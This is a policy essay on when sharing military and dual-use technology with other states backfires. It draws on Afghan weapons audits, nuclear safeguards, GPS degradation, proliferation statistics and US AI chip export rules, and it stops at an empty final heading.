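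The audit shows how poorly the Pentagon could have detected theft, but not how much theft occurred. A rifle whose serial number was never recorded might still have been with an Afghan soldier, and thieves might have taken one that was recorded. There was good reason to worry about theft, because American personnel at Kabul airport counted pallets instead of individual weapons, then let Afghan soldiers drive the weapons to the depots without an escort.

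The Pentagon also started monitoring night-vision devices late, 15 months after it first issued them. But once it did, it could report that 10 of the 2,410 devices were unaccounted for.

The GAO later recorded that the Pentagon had carried out all of the GAO's recommendations, which included tracking every weapon by serial number. Yet SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), an audit by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, found that 43 percent of 474,823 weapon records were incomplete or duplicated. Many of the faults were clerical. The Pentagon used two unlinked databases, and staff typed in entries by hand. After the auditors pointed out the discrepancies, officials cut the mismatches between the databases from 14,822 to 1,136 by correcting the data, which did not require finding any missing rifles.

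SIGAR also looked for the weapons themselves. At a training centre in Kandahar, auditors found all 39 weapons they had picked from the inventory lists. At the Afghan army's central depot, 551 weapons in the inventory book did not match a physical count. Staff blamed recent transfers and deliveries but could not produce the paperwork. The auditors visited only four sites and had no complete inventory list for Kandahar, so nobody can calculate a national loss rate from these results.

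Even with better records, the United States would not have had the power to take weapons back. The same audit found that Afghan forces had over 112,000 more weapons than they currently needed, but Pentagon officials said they had no authority to remove them. When the Afghan government collapsed in 2021, Washington could have used even a perfect inventory only to identify what the Taliban had captured.

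### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors face a similar accounting problem, but they must measure material as well as count objects. A country declares its stock to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. They take the earlier stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there.

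Every measurement has some error, so a shortfall does not prove theft. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. In a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, or about ten bombs' worth. Inspectors can be much more certain about an ordinary power reactor, where they can count the fuel assemblies.

Suppliers now attach stricter conditions than Canada and the United States did when they helped India build the CIRUS reactor. According to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, every American civil nuclear agreement must require peaceful use, IAEA safeguards and physical protection of nuclear material. The partner country also needs American consent to enrich, reprocess or transfer the material.

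Iraq showed that a country could pass inspections and still pursue a bomb. Before 1991, inspectors mostly visited the sites a country had declared. Iraq cooperated at those sites while running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the research centre the inspectors were visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but only in countries that accept it.

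The inspectors did detect cheating in North Korea. In 1992, their analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them see two suspected waste sites. The inspectors had given other governments fourteen years' warning but could not force North Korea to stop, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

### Parts and fuel

A supplier can withhold spare parts without sending inspectors. The United States did this to Iran, which had to use smuggled parts to keep its F-14s flying. Withholding parts works best for complicated machines that wear out quickly.

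Cutting off supplies fails if another supplier steps in. The United States had agreed to provide enriched uranium for India's Tarapur nuclear power station. A 1978 American law barred such exports to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, which India refused to do. The United States stopped supplying the fuel, and in 1982 France agreed to take over. India kept the station running without accepting the wider inspections, so the United States gained little and lost its leverage.

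### Weaker export versions

A supplier can also limit the damage in advance by selling a less capable version, as the United States did with encryption and later with AI chips. This protects the supplier even if the buyer changes sides, as long as the buyer cannot restore the missing capability. But the buyer must be willing to accept the weaker product. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter's administration encouraged American companies to develop an export fighter less capable than the F-16. General Dynamics offered an F-16 with an older engine, and Northrop developed the F-20. Ronald Reagan's administration then sold the standard F-16 more freely, and neither company delivered its less capable fighter to a customer.

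The United States also gave civilians a weaker version of the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite network it had built for its armed forces. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the Pentagon added timing errors to the public signal. The aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported that civilians could find their position to within about 100 metres under the policy and to within 10 metres after it ended.

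Users found a way to correct the errors. A ground station that knows its exact position can calculate the error in the GPS signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, accurate to between 1 and 3 metres, which removed errors that another part of the government was adding. An official question-and-answer page, *Selective Availability*, said that the corrected service would hardly become more accurate when the policy ended.

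### The price of the GPS switch

President Bill Clinton ended the degradation of GPS signals on 1 May 2000. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) cited assessments that this would have minimal impact on national security. The United States could still deny GPS signals in a particular region during a conflict. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) attributes the decision partly to a fear that degrading the signals was making other countries doubt GPS and build their own systems.

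The European Commission's *Galileo* (February 1999) proposed a satellite navigation network that would cost €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion. It warned of "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if Europe did not control the navigation systems on which its safety depended. The United States had refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. The Commission also expected satellite navigation to become a €40 billion world market by 2005 and wanted European companies to have a share.

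Europe's fear that Washington would shut off GPS was not absurd, although Lewis thought there was no chance of it and many American officials suspected that Europe's real motive was commercial. In June 2026 an American order required licences before foreigners could use two of the most advanced AI models, made by Anthropic. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

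China had a stronger military reason to want its own system, because it might one day fight the United States. A retired senior officer traced the decision to build one to the 1996 crisis, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan (Chan, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*). A staff report for a congressional advisory commission found that China built BeiDou to end its military's reliance on GPS, but also to create a navigation industry and gain prestige (USCC, 2017).

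The power to degrade GPS therefore encouraged both projects, but it probably does not fully explain either. Europe went ahead with Galileo after the United States had stopped degrading the signal, and no change in American policy short of giving up control would have reassured the Chinese military.

These doubts hurt the United States beyond lost sales. Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new American military signal, so the United States might have had to jam its own signal to deny Galileo to an enemy. Settling the dispute took four years of difficult negotiations. Europe also brought China into Galileo as a partner, and Lewis expected this to teach China more about navigation satellites.

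In September 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to deliberately degrade the public signal. The feature had been off for seven years, but an advisory board believed that its presence was still causing mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Many phones now use Galileo and BeiDou as well as GPS, so switching off GPS alone would achieve much less than it would have in 1996.

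### Sharing safety technology with rivals

Sometimes a supplier wants its rival to have a technology because it would make both of them safer. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion in one country could start a war that destroys others. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines four cases in which the United States considered sharing technology to prevent such explosions.

From 1961 to 1963, the United States shared basic safety technology with the Soviet Union. This included the idea of the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. The idea was simple enough to explain in public, and a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, did so in a speech in December 1962. Soviet engineers could then design their own lock without American help.

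Later locks were harder to share because they were built deep into the weapon, so explaining how to fit one could reveal how the warhead worked. Much of the skill was also tacit. Ding argues that scientists can pass on such knowledge without giving away secrets only if they have worked together closely enough to trust one another. American and Russian weapons scientists had that relationship after the Cold War, and the United States shared complex safety technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007. It withheld such technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

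Politics could also explain much of this pattern. Russia was on better terms with Washington in the 1990s and already had an advanced arsenal, while Pakistan had only just tested its first bombs. A reliable lock might have made Pakistan more willing to keep assembled weapons ready for use. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock could contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. But hostility alone does not prevent sharing, since the United States helped the Soviet Union during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War.

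If Ding is right, governments need to begin technical cooperation before an emergency. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was eager to learn about nuclear science and safety after relations with the United States improved in the 1970s. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. The nonprofit NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

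RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of nuclear locks to AI. It suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting with China may be safer for the United States than discussing technical matters, which could help China build more capable AI. It also argues that contact between experts now could make later cooperation possible. Talks about such procedures would create some of that contact, but by Ding's reasoning they would be poor preparation for sharing a complex safety technology.

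## How often transfers backfired, and under which conditions

Nobody has compiled a full list of technology transfers, so nobody knows what share backfired. Nuclear assistance has the most complete record, because suppliers have helped few enough countries for researchers to count them. Political scientists have tested whether countries that received this help were more likely to seek or build nuclear weapons. Their answers differ, partly because they counted different kinds of help.

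### Why a list of failures cannot give the risk

If a government shared technology 200 times and ten of those transfers backfired, the risk was 5 percent. A historian who knows only about the ten failures cannot calculate that risk, because they could have come from 20 transfers or from 2,000.

A list of failures is just as unhelpful for finding out what caused them, because it doesn't show how common the suspected cause was among all recipients. Suppose eight of the ten failures involved fragile governments. If 40 of the 200 recipients had fragile governments, transfers to them failed 20 percent of the time (8 of 40), while transfers to stable governments failed about 1 percent of the time (2 of 160). But if 160 of the recipients had fragile governments, the failure rate was 5 percent for both groups (8 of 160 and 2 of 40), and fragility made no difference.

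The Cato Institute has counted the countries that received American arms, but nobody has checked most of them for smaller failures. Dividing the institute's few well-known examples of blowback by that count would therefore probably understate the risk.

### Sensitive nuclear assistance

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) lists every country that received sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000, with at least two sources required for each case. The twelve recipients were Algeria, Brazil, China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Japan, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Taiwan. Three of them (25 percent) had nuclear weapons by 2000, namely China, Israel and Pakistan. Of the roughly 144 other countries in the data, six (about 4 percent) had built nuclear weapons by then. North Korea tested one in 2006.

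The recipients differed from other countries in many ways, so Kroenig used a hazard model. This compares the countries that acquired a bomb in a given year with those that had not yet done so, and estimates how much each factor multiplied the risk of acquiring one. With no other factors in the model, sensitive assistance multiplied that risk by about 28. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, the figure was about eight. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, it was a little over four.

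These estimates are very uncertain because only three recipients had acquired the bomb. The standard errors imply a range of roughly two to 28 for the main estimate, and just over one to 17 among countries with weapons programmes. Kroenig still found an effect when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time, so the result did not depend on any single country, though it did depend on the three together.

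He also paired each recipient with a similar country that had received no help, and found an even larger effect. He matched the pairs on income, industry, alliances and rivalries, but not on how badly their governments wanted a bomb. A determined government is more likely both to find a supplier and to finish the work. The estimate for countries with weapons programmes is therefore the most useful, since all of those governments wanted a bomb to some degree.

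Egypt shows how hard the cases are to classify. Kroenig cites it as a country that never got a bomb because the Soviet Union and China refused to help, but he also lists France as helping Egypt with plutonium reprocessing, beginning in 1980.

A recipient can build a bomb without harming its supplier. The twelve recipients had fourteen supplier relationships, because Pakistan got help from both France and China, and Iran from both China and Pakistan. Only one of the fourteen, the Soviet Union's with China, involved a recipient that built a bomb and became its supplier's enemy. Sensitive assistance therefore appears to have been safer for suppliers than for other countries. North Korea's bomb, for example, threatened the United States and its allies far more than it threatened Pakistan, its supplier.

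### Civilian assistance

Most nuclear help is much less sensitive than supplying a reprocessing plant. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed the same civilian cooperation agreements he had used to study why suppliers help. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or providing a research reactor raised the odds.

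The role of threats makes the result more plausible. Civilian help gives a country engineers and equipment, which lower the cost of building a bomb, but a government with no enemies has little reason to build one. India and Pakistan, the two countries Fuhrmann examined in detail, had both fought wars with neighbours.

The number of agreements a country has signed is only a rough measure of the help it received, because some agreements led to nothing. It may also partly reflect what the country wanted, since a government that hopes to have the option of building a bomb will look for nuclear partners and so sign more agreements.

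*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received technical aid on the fuel cycle through the International Atomic Energy Agency's program for sharing peaceful nuclear technology with its members. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, and includes the steps that can produce bomb material. The agency is not a rival of any country, so the finding is evidence about the effects of the aid, not about sharing technology to win a rivalry.

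### Nuclear energy programmes

Nicholas Miller came to a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted only countries building or operating a reactor to generate electricity, and left out research reactors, training and agreements that never led to a power station.

Twenty-eight countries had a nuclear energy programme at some point up to 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Ten others pursued weapons while they had one, but five of them (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) began building power reactors only after starting their weapons programmes. Argentina was the only country with a power reactor already running when its weapons programme started, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb at all.

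Miller calculated how often countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. In an average year, 0.51 percent of countries with a nuclear energy programme did so, compared with 0.20 percent of those without one. When he counted only reactors already in operation, the rate was lower for countries with a reactor (0.17 percent) than for those without (0.25 percent).

The anti-nuclear group WISE International accused him of playing down the first comparison, in which the rate is more than twice as high for countries with energy programmes. It called that result statistically significant and asked why he had preferred the second comparison. It also argued that including reactors under construction makes the comparison more complete.

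Construction should count, because a country trains engineers and buys equipment long before its first reactor starts, and a measure that leaves out those years could miss much of the effect. But the first comparison is weaker than "more than twice as high" suggests. The percentages correspond to four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years (one country observed for one year) with an energy programme, and eleven in 5,418 country-years without one. If energy programmes made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the fifteen starts in the first group about one time in nine. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability is one in twenty or less. Taken alone, the figures are consistent with a true rate with energy programmes anywhere from a fifth lower than the rate without them to about eight times higher.

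One of the four cases, Iran, is also doubtful. Iran began building a power station in 1975, but construction had stopped by the time the country started its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. When Miller dropped Iran, the difference was no longer close to significant.

Rich industrial countries are more likely to build nuclear power stations and more able to build nuclear bombs. After Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, countries with a nuclear energy programme had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. The estimated link between energy and weapons programmes was negative in seven of his nine main statistical models and not clearly different from zero in any of them.

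WISE International also cited a simpler count, in which ten of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954 had energy programmes at the time. It would make that twelve by moving Australia and Iraq into the group. This count repeats the mistake of judging a risk from the failures alone, since it omits the 28 countries with energy programmes that never sought a bomb. It also includes the five countries that wanted a bomb before they had a power reactor.

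The data on countries that finished a bomb are even more limited. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons with an energy programme succeeded (44 percent), as did three of the eight without one (38 percent). Miller counted North Korea among those without one because it had a power reactor under construction only briefly, and not when it acquired the bomb. Counting it among those with a programme would change the success rates to 50 percent with one and 29 percent without. Two other lists of weapons programmes mostly show higher success rates without an energy programme.

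Miller's data therefore rule out a very large effect from energy programmes, but not a moderate one. They also do not support the claim that nuclear power makes countries less likely to seek weapons. Pro-nuclear campaigners had cited him as evidence for that claim, and WISE International was responding to them.

### How an energy programme can restrain a government

Miller attributes the weak link to other governments' actions. Countries with energy programmes attract inspectors and spies, and they depend on foreign companies for fuel and equipment that sanctions could cut off.

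He tested the idea about spies with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments when the country had an energy programme, and in 52 percent when it did not. But they overestimated it in 48 percent of assessments when the country had an energy programme, and in 15 percent when it did not, so assessments of countries with energy programmes were not much more accurate overall. Energy programmes seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them better informed.

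Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were under American sanctions in 29 percent of the years when they had a nuclear energy programme, and in 9 percent of the years when they did not. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over Taiwan's nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had hoped to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product of generating electricity, but it relied on American heavy water and later on American enriched uranium, which came with inspections.

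Taiwan, like South Korea, also depended on the United States for its defence, so a threat to its fuel supply was only one of several reasons to comply. A country less dependent on its supplier could have ignored the same threat. Energy programmes looked fairly safe partly because governments had worried about them and built safeguards, so the finding would not apply to technology that suppliers handed over without inspections or the means to cut off supplies.

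### Help that slowed a programme

Alexander Montgomery argued in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that nuclear assistance can impede a recipient's programme. In earlier work, which Kroenig discusses, he stressed that countries without tacit knowledge would still struggle after receiving designs and equipment. A government that buys a plant may also neglect to train its own engineers, who then cannot repair it.

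By Kroenig's count, Pakistan gave Libya as broad a range of nuclear assistance as any country on his list received. But Libya never came close to a bomb, and it agreed to give up the programme in 2003.

In *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Hymans (2011) used Yugoslavia to argue that civilian help can also make it easier for a poor country's best scientists to emigrate, by giving them foreign training and contacts. Most Chinese scientists, by contrast, came home from the Soviet Union and had a large state programme to work in.

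Montgomery and Kroenig could both be right. Eight of the twelve recipients of sensitive help still had no bomb by 2006, so help alone was not enough. It could have saved China years and wasted Libya's money, yet still had a positive effect on average.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. India made the plutonium for its first bomb in a research reactor. Fuhrmann counts that reactor as help, but Kroenig does not count it as sensitive assistance, and Miller does not count it as an energy programme. Seven countries had no power reactor at any point while they pursued nuclear weapons. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, signed agreements related to nuclear power, according to Fuhrmann's data. Depending on when each country signed, the same weapons programme can therefore support Fuhrmann's finding and count against a link in Miller's study.

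All of the studies also cover very few cases in which a country acquired a bomb or started a weapons programme. With nine acquisitions or fifteen new programmes, reclassifying one country can change the result, and no statistical method can make up for having so few cases.

A country can also seek nuclear help because it already wants a bomb, rather than wanting a bomb because it received help. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister around 1970, later said that the power reactor he had wanted could provide electricity and, "if you decided later on, it could make an atomic bomb". Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in Iraq's weapons programme, recalled that in 1973 Iraq decided to buy a research reactor and a reprocessing plant under the pretence of preparing for nuclear power. WISE International quotes both men to show, rightly, that civilian and military programmes are connected, but both statements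 describe governments that already had a weapon in mind when they sought a reactor.

Miller tried to reduce this problem by comparing each year's energy programme with weapons decisions the following year. That helps only if governments decide quickly. A leader who wants the option of a bomb may buy a reactor ten years before ordering a weapons programme, and the data would show the reactor coming first.

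How suppliers choose recipients could also bias the results in either direction. Fuhrmann found that they favour allies and countries with which they share an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb, which would make nuclear help look more harmful than it was. An ally under American protection has less reason to want one, which would make help look safer than it was.

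There is fairly strong evidence that sensitive assistance made a bomb more likely. The statistics agree with the history of China, Israel and Pakistan, and the help provided exactly what a weapons programme lacks. The evidence on ordinary civilian help is weaker. Such help probably mattered most where a threatened government was already interested in weapons, as in India.

### Whether military aid bought cooperation

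Suppliers of conventional weapons usually hope for influence in return. In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), Sullivan, Tessman and Li used data from 1990 to 2004 to test whether American military aid leads recipients to cooperate more. They found that, with few exceptions, countries receiving more aid cooperated less with the United States. They also found that when a recipient cooperated more, its aid tended to fall afterwards.

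One possible explanation is that Washington gives large amounts of aid to governments that know it cannot do without them. Pakistan, for example, continued its nuclear programme in the 1980s because the United States needed its help in Afghanistan. But Washington may also give the most aid to some governments because they are uncooperative. Sullivan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by jointly estimating how aid affects cooperation and how cooperation affects aid, though such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

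The study covers years when the United States had no rival superpower, so recipients could not easily threaten to change sides. It also measured everyday diplomatic cooperation, and a country can be uncooperative without becoming an enemy or losing its weapons to one. The result casts doubt on the idea that supplying arms makes recipients loyal, but it does not show how often arms transfers backfire.

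### Two transfers that worked

In September 1940 Britain was fighting Germany without a major ally in Europe, and its factories were under air attack. A delegation led by the scientist Henry Tizard took some of the country's most valuable military secrets to Washington, including the cavity magnetron, which could generate short radio waves at far higher power than American equipment could. Short waves made radar precise, and made it compact enough to fit in an aircraft.

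The United States was still neutral, and Britain did not demand anything specific in exchange. It wanted American industry to develop and mass-produce the technology. American engineers soon copied the magnetron, and a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed radar sets around it. Allied aircraft used such sets to find surfaced German submarines at night. Germany eventually got a magnetron from a British bomber it shot down near Rotterdam in 1943, not from the Americans.

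Sharing radar with the United States did not give Britain a lasting claim on American secrets, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 showed. But the United States never used radar against Britain, and by 1946 the transfer had already achieved what Britain wanted.

American nuclear cooperation with Japan has lasted much longer. The two countries signed their first agreement in 1955, a year after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Washington wanted to calm Japanese anger about nuclear technology and keep Japan on its side in the Cold War. It supplied research reactors and enriched uranium, and American companies later licensed their power reactor designs to Japanese manufacturers.

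Japan has never pursued nuclear weapons, although its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea all have them. Miller lists several reasons, including American protection, public opposition and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says their effects are hard to separate. The nuclear industry became another restraint, because a weapons programme could have ended its uranium imports. After North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials opposed even considering a Japanese bomb.

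This success depends on Japan's continued restraint. Japan has more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, some of it stored in Europe, enough for about 5,000 bombs. WISE International argues that Japan has in effect acquired the ability to make weapons. It also doubts that sanctions would deter an American ally for long, given that the United States restored nuclear trade with India. If Japan built a bomb, that would be proliferation but not necessarily blowback, because Japan would probably still be an American ally.

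### Comparing the cases

The table below compares these two successes with eleven other transfers. It leaves out encryption because most of the conditions describe a single recipient, and companies sold encryption to customers worldwide.

"Shared enemy only" means the supplier and recipient had little in common besides an enemy. "Production know-how" means the supplier taught the recipient how to make something, not just how to use it. "Skill and military aims" is "yes" if the recipient was already competent in the field and already wanted a military use, and "partly" if only one of these was true. A recipient was independent if it could go on using or developing the technology without the supplier. The "harm" column covers harm to the supplier and its allies.

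| Transfer | Harm | Shared enemy only | Fragile recipient | Production know-how | Skill and military aims | Independent of supplier | Went through an intermediary | Available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear aid to China, 1950s | Large | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| British jet engines to the Soviet Union, 1946–47 | Large | Buyer was the rival | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
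| American bearing grinders to the Soviet Union, 1972 | Uncertain | Buyer was the rival | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Canadian and American reactor supplies to India, 1950s | Indirect | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| American reactor and training for Iran, 1957–79 | Small | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| American F-14s to Iran, 1970s | Small | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
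| American arms to China, 1980s | Small | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| American dual-use goods to Iraq, 1980s | Moderate | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| American Stingers to Afghan fighters, 1986 on | Small | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| American arms to Syrian rebels, 2010s | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
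| American arms to Iraqi and Afghan forces, after 2003 | Moderate | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| British radar to the United States, 1940 | None | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| American nuclear cooperation with Japan, 1955 on | None so far | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

The relationship between supplier and recipient best separates the successes from the failures. Britain and the United States, and later the United States and Japan, had stable governments and stronger ties, such as trade and similar political systems. In ten of the eleven other cases, a shared enemy was all or much of what held the two together, or the recipient was fragile or already the rival.

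India is the exception, since it was a stable democracy whose good relations with Canada did not depend on a common enemy. Even a friendly recipient can have its own reasons to misuse a technology, and the problem in India's case was a loosely worded agreement.

Transfers to fragile governments fail in different ways from transfers based on a shared enemy. When the Shah fell, the United States suddenly lost Iran's friendship. The governments of Iraq and Afghanistan stayed friendly but could not hold on to their weapons. China's government was stable enough to keep everything the Soviet Union had given it, which made the break between them more damaging for Moscow.

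Both successful transfers included production know-how, but only two of the other eleven clearly did. This is probably because suppliers teach the most to the countries they trust most, so the pattern does not show that teaching production know-how makes a transfer safe.

The recipient's skill and independence seem to determine how much a transfer matters, whether it helps or harms the supplier. The American radar engineers of 1940, like the Soviet engineers who copied the Nene, were highly skilled, wanted a weapon and did not need the supplier once they had a sample. As a result, both transfers were extremely useful, the magnetron to Britain's side and the Nene to its enemy. A supplier that chooses less capable partners to reduce the danger therefore also reduces what it gains.

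Foreign availability has a similar effect. India could have bought a reactor from Britain or France, so Canada is only partly responsible for what followed. The United States likewise deserves only part of the credit for Japan's civilian nuclear industry, because Japan could also have bought from other suppliers. Intermediaries mattered in too few of the cases to conclude much about their effect. Pakistan's control of distribution clearly made the Stingers harder to track, but some would have been lost anyway because Afghanistan had so many armed factions.

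### How far to trust the comparison

Thirteen cases, only two of them successes, are too few to establish which of seven conditions matter. A condition that half of all transfers met would be absent from both successes by chance one time in four. With seven such conditions, one or two would probably seem to separate success from failure even if none had any effect.

The two successes, like the failures, are famous cases, and ordinary transfers may look different. South Korea does not fit the pattern in the table. The United States armed it mainly because of a shared enemy, and its army seized power in 1961 and again in 1979–80, yet it remained an ally. The threat from North Korea never went away, so each new government still needed American protection, whereas Iran's new rulers in 1979 did not think they needed it. It may therefore be better to ask whether the shared enemy will last, and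 whether the next government will fear it too, than whether the alliance is based on having one.

Hindsight also affects the coding. The Shah's government is easy to code as fragile today, but on the last day of 1977, little more than a year before the Shah fled, President Jimmy Carter toasted Iran as "an island of stability". Even when a condition explains why a transfer backfired, it doesn't help officials avoid another failure if they can recognise it only afterwards.

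## Exports of AI chips

Officials who license AI chips today must judge each buyer without knowing how the sale will turn out. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used to train advanced AI models, and China is a large potential customer and the main rival. Since 2022 the United States has barred sales of its best chips to China, allowed sales of weaker ones, restricted some of those, and then approved sales of a stronger one.

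### Why computing power matters

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its data well. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H200s would train the model in about three and a half months, while a thousand would need almost three years.

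Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but a popular service needs a lot of computation because it produces tokens for millions of people. The chip must also repeatedly read the parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. A country with more chips can train larger models, test more ideas and run more copies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, lists the uses that worry the US government, including weapons development and cyber-espionage.

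### Deny the chips or spread them

One strategy is to deny China computing power. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Supporters argue that Chinese AI developers lack chips more than anything else. China has skilled engineers, plenty of electricity and access to published research. But it cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from the Netherlands, so its factories struggle to make enough competitive chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced controls could decide whether China matched the United States in powerful AI at all. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policy.

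The other strategy is to sell, so that foreign developers depend on American products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Programmers who learn Nvidia's software write code that they must adapt to run on other chips. On this view, each refused sale creates a customer for Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and gives it money and experience that help it compete in other countries later. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had helped cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50. He was defending his own sales, but the worry is reasonable, because American satellite makers had also lost customers after 1999.

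Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or of factory capacity. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, imports add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei. If it has unsold chips, imports deprive it of revenue it would have spent on developing better ones.

Few people in the debate oppose all export controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chip industry's trade group, called them an important tool for national security while commenting on a rule that many of its members disliked.

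### From the 2022 controls to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rule covered a chip only if its processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips both exceeded set limits. Nvidia continued selling to China by making versions of its chips with slower data links, the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits to cover those versions.

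In its last days the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies and partners (*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Most other countries would have faced limits on how much they could buy, though data centre operators could have bought more by meeting security conditions. The rule combined the two strategies, since it would have spread American chips on terms meant to keep them from China. Industry and partner governments protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not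 formally rescind it until November 2026.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies would propose chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the government could support them with loans and diplomacy. The order's stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Eisenhower subsidised research reactors in the 1950s partly for the same reason, to win over other countries before a rival did.

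US policy on chip exports to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers in China" if the government received 25 percent.

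The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of refusing such exports by default. The rule sets a ceiling of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,400, so officials could now approve chips more than six times as powerful as those Washington had been arguing over months earlier.

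Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exporters also may not ship more than half as many units of a chip to China as they have shipped to customers in the United States. Because this limit applies to each product separately, it ensures that China receives fewer H200s than American buyers but does not cap the total computing power China can import.

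### What the House records show

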